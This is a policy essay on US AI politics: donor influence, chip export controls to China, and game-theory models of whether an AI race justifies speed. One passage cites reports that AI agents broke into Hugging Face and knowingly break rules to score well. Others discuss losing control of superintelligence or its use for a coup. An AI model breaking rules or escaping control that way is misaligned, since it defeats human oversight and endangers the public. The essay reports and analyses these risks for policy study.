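Leading the Future mentioned China in its founding aims, but some of its advertisements focused on party loyalty instead. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One of the network's ads praised a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Their makers evidently thought party loyalty would win more votes than AI policy.

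Americans have plenty of local reasons to oppose data centers, although Doug Kelly, who heads the Meta-funded American Edge Project, claims that Chinese propaganda is persuading them to. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building AI data centers in their own area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. Gage reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their choice or a major part of it. Hashim nevertheless thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since a loyal Democrat can care a great deal about data centers and still vote Democratic as usual.

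Poll results on AI speed and safety depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's policy group, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer such rules. Schmidt's group wants America to outcompete China, so it had little reason to encourage people to choose rules over speed.

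But people who chose rules over speed may have assumed that the United States would stay ahead anyway. A harder question is whether they would accept safety tests that delayed American models by three months if a Chinese model might then become the world's best. Their answers would probably vary greatly depending on whether the policy was described as "waiting three months" or "letting China win." The Gallup result therefore shows that Americans don't want speed for its own sake, but it reveals less about how much risk they would accept to stay ahead of China.

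### What political scientists have found

The best evidence that money buys access comes from an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers chose at random which offices would learn that the visitors were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told the visitors were donors.

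Because the offices were assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by donors being better informed or having more important business. But the experiment didn't track what happened after the meetings, so we don't know whether any visitor changed a vote. If small donors are received this well, someone who can spend $8 million against a candidate should easily get a meeting. Access may also be why Leading the Future paid for ads supporting candidates in safe seats, who didn't need the help to win but might remember who provided it.

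Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence over policy itself in a 2014 study of 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they compared the views of people with middle incomes, the views of people richer than 90% of Americans, and the positions of major interest groups with whether the government adopted the change within four years. The views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups helped predict adoption. Once Gilens and Page took these into account, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

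One serious objection to Gilens and Page's study is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so it's hard to tell whose opinion counted. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups' majorities disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the study's method would badly underestimate average citizens' influence even if that influence were large.

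The study is also a poor guide to the influence of AI donors. Americans at the 90th income percentile are typically far less wealthy than major super PAC donors. The result for interest groups is more relevant, but the study doesn't separate the effect of campaign donations from other possible sources of influence, such as a group's members, its expertise or the jobs it provides.

### How much of American AI policy can donations explain?

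Leading the Future could not have caused Washington's turn against AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz made its first gift to the group on August 22, 2025. By then Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI safety, the House had passed a ban on state AI laws, and the White House had published its AI Action Plan.

The inauguration gifts came before all of those decisions, and Campaign Legal Center argues that they produced clear "returns" in policy. But Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke Biden's order, before anyone gave to the inauguration. Earlier donors may have mattered more. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Yet he also supported California's AI safety bill that year, so his money doesn't easily explain a policy of fewer safety rules.

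Access explains some decisions better than donations do. In May 2026 David Sacks phoned President Trump on the morning of a signing ceremony and helped stop it. He could do so because he had worked in the White House and Trump trusted him. Donations can help people build that kind of relationship, but Anthropic's $40 million didn't give Amodei the same influence over Trump.

Politicians also have an economic reason to protect AI companies. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in a market economy because governments depend on its investment. An official who wants jobs and growth will try to keep large investors happy even if those investors never donate or lobby. The four biggest AI spenders plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, over 2% of the American economy, although some of that will be spent abroad. A president who tried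 to stop that investment would risk a fall in the stock market and perhaps a recession.

This domestic explanation is stronger than one based on campaign money. It can explain why politicians who owe the industry nothing still hesitate to slow it down, and it would hold even if every donor were sincere about China. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will be a useful test, because many of its members won despite the industry's money or without needing it. If they are still lenient with AI companies, fear of China or dependence on AI investment will be a better explanation than donations.

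## Why do companies that all cite China want opposite rules on chip exports?

Washington's decisions about chip exports are a better guide to its priorities than speeches about China, because banning sales of advanced chips to China costs American companies a great deal of money, while approving a power plant in order to beat China costs them nothing. A government bent on winning would presumably accept that cost, since Chinese developers are short of computing power. Washington accepted it in 2022, began to relax the rules in 2025, and tightened them again in November 2026. Throughout, both supporters and opponents of selling the chips said they were trying to beat China.

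AI companies need chips to run experiments, train models and answer users' questions. Ideas about how to build models spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, but a chip can be in only one data center at a time. Most of the best chips come from one American company, Nvidia. Its main Chinese competitor, Huawei, produces far less computing power.

### Controls that tightened every year

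The Biden administration first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022. Companies needed a license to sell China chips that exceeded set performance limits, and officials would normally refuse it. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just inside the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which met the new limits. In December 2024 the administration extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need.

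The Biden administration issued its broadest export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its final days in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with terms that depended on the buyer's country, and restricted exports of the weights of some closed models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

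### Selling the H20, then the H200

Trump's officials were at first stricter than Biden's about the H20. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that even this chip needed an export license, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it could no longer use. The H20 is poor for training large models but good for inference, or running a finished model for its users.

The administration changed its mind in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the change to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if China had none. The next month Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

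Beijing then discouraged the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC that America would sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark offended officials in China, where people remember how Britain forced the country to accept opium. The officials told developers not to buy the H20, and Phenomenal World reports that China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips a few weeks later.

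In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second most advanced AI chip. Nvidia would pay 25%, which Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) describes as an export tax. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse license applications for these sales, but would now judge each one separately. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters had to certify that the American market had enough chips, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States, and check who would use them, including remote users.

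The payments are hard to explain as a security measure, because Nvidia paying 25% doesn't make an H200 any less useful to the Chinese military. They make more sense as a price for permission to sell, which would mean the government has decided to accept the risk.

By May 2026 officials had approved licenses for some Chinese customers, but Huang said in an interview that Nvidia's financial forecast still included nothing from China (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*).

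Many members of Congress wanted stricter rules. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to computing power that foreigners rent. A House committee also approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales.

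### The rule that took effect on the day of the summit

Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that companies based in China needed a license for advanced chips even when they operated elsewhere. According to Quartz (2026), the concern was that Chinese AI companies were acquiring chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in a Malaysian data center owned by another company. Rented capacity abroad had become one of the main sources of computing power for Chinese developers.

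On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this. It took effect on November 19, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equal to roughly 760 H200s.
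- Data centers that already provide that much to such companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from these countries to train "advanced SI models" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", but here it just means AI, as the administration has used the term for all AI since September 2026. The rule still targets frontier development in China, and if officials enforce it, Chinese developers could lose a large share of the advanced chips they use.

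### Reaching AGI first, or selling to everyone

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and many of Biden's officials took winning the AI race to mean being the first to build AI powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, take it to mean that the world runs on American technology. Transformer quotes Nvidia calling export controls "misguided" and saying that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Amodei therefore sees an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center as a loss, while Huang sees a loss when a data center anywhere uses a Huawei chip.

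Huang doesn't oppose all export controls. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia supports them and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to Fortune (2025). Amodei thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

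The case for withholding chips starts with China's limited ability to make them. Buying large numbers of Nvidia's H200s would save it years of waiting for its own factories. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country with more chips will be able to run more of those systems, so its lead could grow when it matters most. The US government can't take back chips that Nvidia sells today, and they may still be running then.

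Selling may not keep China dependent either. Beijing was planning to replace foreign technology even while Washington was allowing sales. Kyle Chan says in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) that the more influential parts of Beijing want China to stop relying on Nvidia altogether. If so, American chips would help Chinese developers until Huawei could supply them, and then Beijing would drop Nvidia.

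The case for selling is that export restrictions push Chinese developers toward Huawei. Developers write software for the chips they have, which makes those chips more useful to everyone. Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will do that work for Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei can spend their money on designing better ones. Huang warns that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. People around the world already download Chinese open-weight models, and if those models come to run best on Huawei's chips, buyers in other countries will have a reason to choose Huawei too. Washington would also lose the ability to threaten Chinese companies with a cutoff of Nvidia chips, because they would no longer be buying them.

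Much of this disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. If it is three years away, Huawei's market share in 2035 hardly matters, and every chip that Chinese developers lack until then could matter. If it is twenty years away, a head start of a few months will probably fade, but American chipmakers might never win back the customers they lost. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who doubts that AGI is near, can therefore support chip sales and still care as much as Amodei about beating China.

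Huang weakened his own case in May 2026 when he said that China had "all the chips they need", because a country with enough chips won't depend on Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder had also just told investors that he lacked the resources to train larger models.

Anyone who wants China to stay dependent should sell it chips but not the machines for making them. Washington roughly followed this policy for most of 2026, but it wasn't properly tested because Beijing was reluctant to buy the chips.

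### Positions that suit their holders

Each company wants rules that would help its own business. Nvidia sells chips and would like to stop Huawei from becoming a global competitor. Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, and it competes for customers with Chinese developers whose models are much cheaper. Anthropic benefited when Moonshot ran short of computing capacity after unveiling Kimi K3.

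Amazon and Microsoft fit the pattern too. The trade group that represents them, the Information Technology Industry Council, has 80 members, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026). Transformer reports that the group has opposed tighter export controls. But Amazon and Microsoft both supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put their own chip orders ahead of Chinese ones.

Brown reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* that after Huang met Republican senators in December 2025, one senator said he didn't blame Huang for wanting to sell to China, but wouldn't go to him for "objective advice" about it. The same caution applies to Amodei's advice on chip exports.

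But business interests don't explain everyone's position. In 2024, before Chinese models were taking many of Anthropic's customers, Amodei was already calling for a group of allies to deny their rivals key chips. Biden's officials, who had no models to sell, held a similar view. None of the companies that Sacks is known to have invested in obviously gains when Nvidia sells chips to China. The founder of one of them, Elon Musk, supported tighter controls in November 2026.

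### Lobbying, fear of China, or a trade deal

The loosening of chip export rules in 2025 fits the domestic explanation. When the administration asked for ideas for its AI strategy that March, Phenomenal World notes, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware. By July Huang had persuaded Trump to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, though China was no less of a competitor than it had been in March. Trump also had a personal stake in Nvidia, worth up to $62 million according to a related headline in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

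But Huang won Trump over with an argument about China. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that he largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for national security, because it would keep the country dependent and stop it from developing its own chips. If they believed him, lobbying changed the policy by changing what officials thought would beat China, so it's hard to say whether lobbying or rivalry with China better explains the policy.

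Nvidia's losses fit the rivalry explanation better. Nvidia helped pay for Trump's inauguration, and Huang is a close ally of the president. If Washington simply did what rich companies wanted, it would not have blocked the H20 three months after the inauguration or acted against rented chips in November 2026.

Someone can support chip controls without wanting an AI race, however, because a country can deny its rival chips and still slow its own AI development. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican Tim Scott said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military but also to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

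The November rule followed months of dispute within the administration. Caputo and Curi's sources say that in May, in August and on November 5, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, and that Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others argued for the controls, and Musk backed them by phone. Lutnick warned that controls would "start a trade war with China". The Commerce Department denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick. But its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told Waldvogel and colleagues that this unusual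 wording suggested the Commerce Department had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line".

Officials with no chips to sell had pressed for action for about a year, so fear of China was clearly part of the reason for the rule, but it wasn't enough by itself. According to these accounts, one cabinet secretary blocked the others for six months. A government that put beating China first would probably have acted in May. The rule came out only after journalists reported that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, and after an election that gave Democrats the power to investigate it. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang has since told Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, though he says Nvidia didn't know.

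Trump's remarks suggest trade as a third explanation. Hours after the rule came out, he told reporters that "you could have a blow-up with China" and that he understood both sides. The Straits Times notes that he often takes punitive steps on technology before meeting Chinese leaders, which would give him something to trade away. Some China hawks also read the H20 decision as a concession ahead of trade talks.

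There is little evidence that Trump traded chips for anything. Before the Shenzhen summit, American officials said that he didn't plan to raise Nvidia and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The two leaders were warm in public but left their disputes over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

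There is better evidence that Washington held back because it feared retaliation. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, found that by November 2026 the Commerce Department had not added a company to its Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, in more than a year. Decisions to avoid antagonizing China increasingly frustrated national security officials. If fear of retaliation slowed enforcement, the rivalry is real, but it made Washington more cautious about chips.

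Trump's administration has often put Nvidia's revenue, access to rare earths and good relations with Xi ahead of the American lead in AI. It doesn't seem to expect the loser of an AI race to be dominated forever. This counts against the version of the rivalry explanation in which beating China overrides everything else, but less against a milder version in which officials want to stay ahead while also pursuing other goals.

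Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get licenses. The US-China trade truce expires on January 10, so officials may have to decide on those licenses during another round of trade talks.

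## If the rivalry is real, does it justify going faster?

Trump's officials don't seem to expect the winner of an AI race to dominate the loser forever, but some of the best-known advocates of speed do. Their argument doesn't depend on why American companies are in a hurry, and it has five premises:

1. AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage.
2. China would get this advantage if the United States didn't get it first.
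3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra danger of developing AI in haste.
4. Going faster makes a Chinese victory less likely.
5. No safer policy would work as well.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all are true. Advocates of speed can reply that a one-in-three chance is enough to act on when national survival is at stake. That would be a good reply if haste only cost money, but critics think it threatens survival too.

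### Two plans for using a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly for safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He thinks the greatest danger is a tight race, in which each side drops its precautions for fear that the other will get there first. A country with a healthy lead could use part of it to do extra work on controlling its AI when the risk is highest. A country a year ahead could stop for six months to fix a flaw and still be in front, but one only two months ahead could not. Washington would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

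Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast, according to Lawfare. That gave him a financial interest in being believed, though his forecast may still be right.

Dario Amodei's 2024 plan, in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI first, relies more on bargaining with the countries that lose the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) highlights two phrases that show how large a lead he had in mind: "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". In effect, Amodei wanted to make America's primacy after the Soviet collapse permanent and share it among democracies.

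Both plans are arguments for being ahead. They support going faster only if speed is what produces the lead.

### Could a lead be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". A country with much better AI than its rivals could still fall far short of that, because a nuclear-armed rival could destroy its cities. The leading country would need some way to prevent retaliation.

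*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent by making the ocean "transparent" so that submarines can be found, tracking mobile missile launchers, or making missile defense work. It also describes a lesser kind of dominance, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear weapons usable. According to Rendall and colleagues, however, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

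The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. They also cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which suggests that armies take a long time to turn such advances into strength. Armies still need weapons manufactured in large numbers.

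A small lead could become a large one if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, they note, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A country with a three-month head start would then make as much progress in those months as now takes two and a half years. Three months is roughly the current gap between the best public American models and the best Chinese open ones. That gap hardly matters now, but the possibility that it could grow so much is the best reason to take the first premise seriously.

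But the same speedup would make AI harder to control, because engineers would have only weeks to check systems they would otherwise have studied for years. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overwhelm the world's armies would also be the worst one to lose control of. If nobody controls it, no country has the advantage. So the first premise is most plausible in the situation where rushing is most dangerous.

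### How quickly American advances reach China

The second and fourth premises depend on how fast knowledge spreads. Chinese developers can read American papers, download open models and distill closed ones. They might also steal a model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a security scale from 1 to 5, where a company at level 5 could withstand the best-equipped government spies. When they wrote in 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3.

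Suppose an American company needs twelve months to build a model and a Chinese company needs another three to copy it, so China has the model after fifteen months. If the American company finishes in six months instead, China has it after nine. The American lead is still three months, but China gets the model six months sooner.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants Americans to have extra months to spend on safety, but in this example going faster adds none. Only measures that slow copying, such as better security or tighter chip controls, would add time.

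Advocates of speed have several answers. Aschenbrenner wants drastically better security at American laboratories to stop the leaks. A stolen model also needs chips to run on, and the United States has far more of them. If AI systems do the work of researchers or soldiers, a country with five times the computing power can run about five times as many copies of the same model. Three months may also be worth more when AI is advancing quickly, as the tenfold example shows. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek make their own discoveries and would not stop if the Americans did.

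These answers help, but they are in tension. If copying stays easy, neither country is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the other. If Americans make copying hard, China will probably fall further behind because it is short of chips, so there is less need to hurry. The case for speed is strongest if China can nearly match the United States without copying and a few months could decide the outcome. That could happen, though Chinese companies are keeping up partly by learning from American models.

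### How competitors trade safety for speed

The best-known model of the danger is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

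A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e*, since the result matters only if the AI works. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely, by *ε*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

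se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 1, maximum enmity and two teams, *s* is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases with *μ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
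|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams have more information. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety to catch up. When all the teams can see each other's progress, a leader with a close rival will cut its precautions to stay ahead. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

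That last result supports Aschenbrenner, because a leader that is further ahead chooses more safety. With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. But halving the enmity doubles that level to 0.6 with the same lead.

The second team also doesn't have to be Chinese, since OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals. If Chinese companies fell a year behind, the American leader would still have an American rival just behind it. The US could use a national lead for safety only if somebody made all the leading American companies slow down together. Neither Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" over China nor a faster pace would make them do so.

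The percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that being safer always slows a team down and that every team is determined to build the AI. Nobody knows the real value of *μ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If cutting corners hardly helps a team get ahead, *μ* is high and even bitter rivals will be careful.

Some advocates of racing deny that speed and safety conflict. They argue that researchers learn to control powerful AI by studying it, and that better models can help with the research. On this view, slowing down would delay safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but reply that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have only half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests also do little good unless somebody can stop when the results are bad, and a country that is racing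 has the least freedom to stop. Other protections, such as laws against misuse or an agreement to prevent war, take time no matter how capable the models are.

### Weighing defeat against disaster

How much danger the United States should accept depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as disastrous as losing control. Leaders who care only about their country's survival will build superintelligence, because that is the smaller risk.

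The answer changes if human extinction is worse than Chinese domination. Suppose the 20% risk from holding back is entirely a risk of domination, the 10% risk from building is a risk of extinction, and extinction is three times as bad. Building then has 1.5 times the expected harm of holding back. The answer also changes if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence is below 10%, or if an agreement could reduce both dangers. None of these figures is measured, so people with different fears can reach opposite conclusions without any mistake in logic.

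The American physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice during the Manhattan Project, when some scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than 10%.

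Nobody can calculate the risk from AI as the physicists did for the bomb. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to humanity's survival or that it was no threat at all. They also cite investigations of OpenAI's agents, which broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to score well. This evidence shows that developers can't yet rely on their systems to obey, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would turn on people.

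An American victory could go badly too. Advocates of speed usually want the United States to win because it is a democracy, and a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party could be a terrible place to live. But Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming power at home as abroad. A company, a project leader or a few security officials could use it to stage a coup. The danger would be greater after a race, because the winners would have worked quickly and in secret. So the third premise should be judged by comparing a Chinese victory with the realistic range of American ones, including some that would end American democracy.

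### When does restraint pay?

Advocates of going faster often say that the United States has no choice. An online comment quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reads, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

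The following table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the United States. China's payoffs mirror it.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to the United States. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is when China is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

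If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. That is 1 more than the 1 + 3*p* from not racing, whatever China does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it. Both countries race and get 2 each, though each would have got 4 if neither had raced.

The whole disagreement is about whether a country is better off racing alone than if both sides hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is worse off, because even a country that raced alone would risk war, loss of control of the AI and the end of its own democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side needs only reasonable confidence that the other will hold back. In their example, with the payoffs in the order their argument requires, a probability of just over 11% is enough.

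RAND researchers have worked out when each kind of table applies. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let *A* be the value of getting AGI first and *B* the value of getting it second. If only one country speeds up, the slower country still has a chance *x* of winning. Speeding up by either country costs both of them *c* in shared danger. The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if:

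(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 100 to a country, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country wins a quarter of the time. If equal speeds give even odds, a country that speeds up while its rival doesn't raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, a gain of 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the harm it suffers from the shared danger is less than 20, both countries will speed up. If the harm is greater, joint restraint becomes stable, but joint racing is stable too, and the countries still have to reach the better of the two outcomes.

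If the runner-up can quickly copy the winner, coming second might be worth 70 instead of 20, and the gain from speeding up falls to 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. Restraint then becomes stable at a much lower level of danger. Leaks from American laboratories therefore weaken the case for racing, both because they help China and because they make winning less valuable.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that repeatedly choose between racing and restraint until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to keep up if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development is profitable in the meantime. It also helps if each country can detect cheating and respond by racing. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that dangers accumulating over time could also make cooperation possible.

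Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and change it in three steps. First, they lower the value of both sides racing because of the risks. Then they lower the value of racing alone because a lead may not be decisive. Third, they raise the value of joint restraint because countries that cooperate could reduce the dangers further. The next table shows how much confidence in the other side each version requires.

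| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Holding back pays if the other side is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | more than 50% likely to hold back |
| With a higher reward for racing alone | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | never |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | more than 11% likely |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, at first | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never |
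| The same, after the first two steps | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never (a tie if it is certain) |
| The same, after the third step | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | more than 33% likely |

Even after the first two steps, counting the risks of a race and doubting the prize, a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back. The third step reverses this result, so the paper's conclusion rests heavily on the claim that cooperation would bring large benefits. The paper warns readers to attach little weight to the exact numbers, but the order of the payoffs leads to the same point.

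Governments also act on the payoffs they believe they face. If American leaders see a prisoner's dilemma, they will race even when Chinese leaders see a trust dilemma and would have held back. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way, but Washington and Beijing now see them differently.

### Provoking a rival that isn't yet racing

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of an American sprint: China might overtake the United States, the two might go to war, or both might lose control of AI. The first two count directly against the premise that speed makes a Chinese victory less likely.

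Chinese leaders haven't yet pooled the country's chips or put AGI first, but an American sprint could persuade them to do both. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this objection to both racing and talk of a race, arguing that such talk makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Advocates of racing can answer that Chinese leaders might change course anyway. American restraint wouldn't guarantee Chinese restraint either, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after the United States had given up its own.

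A sprint could also lead to war, because a country that expects its rival to gain permanent control has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman think a US sprint would seriously risk this except in three cases. China might not realize how important superintelligence was, but then it wouldn't be racing to build it. The United States might keep its project secret, but satellites can detect large data centers. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

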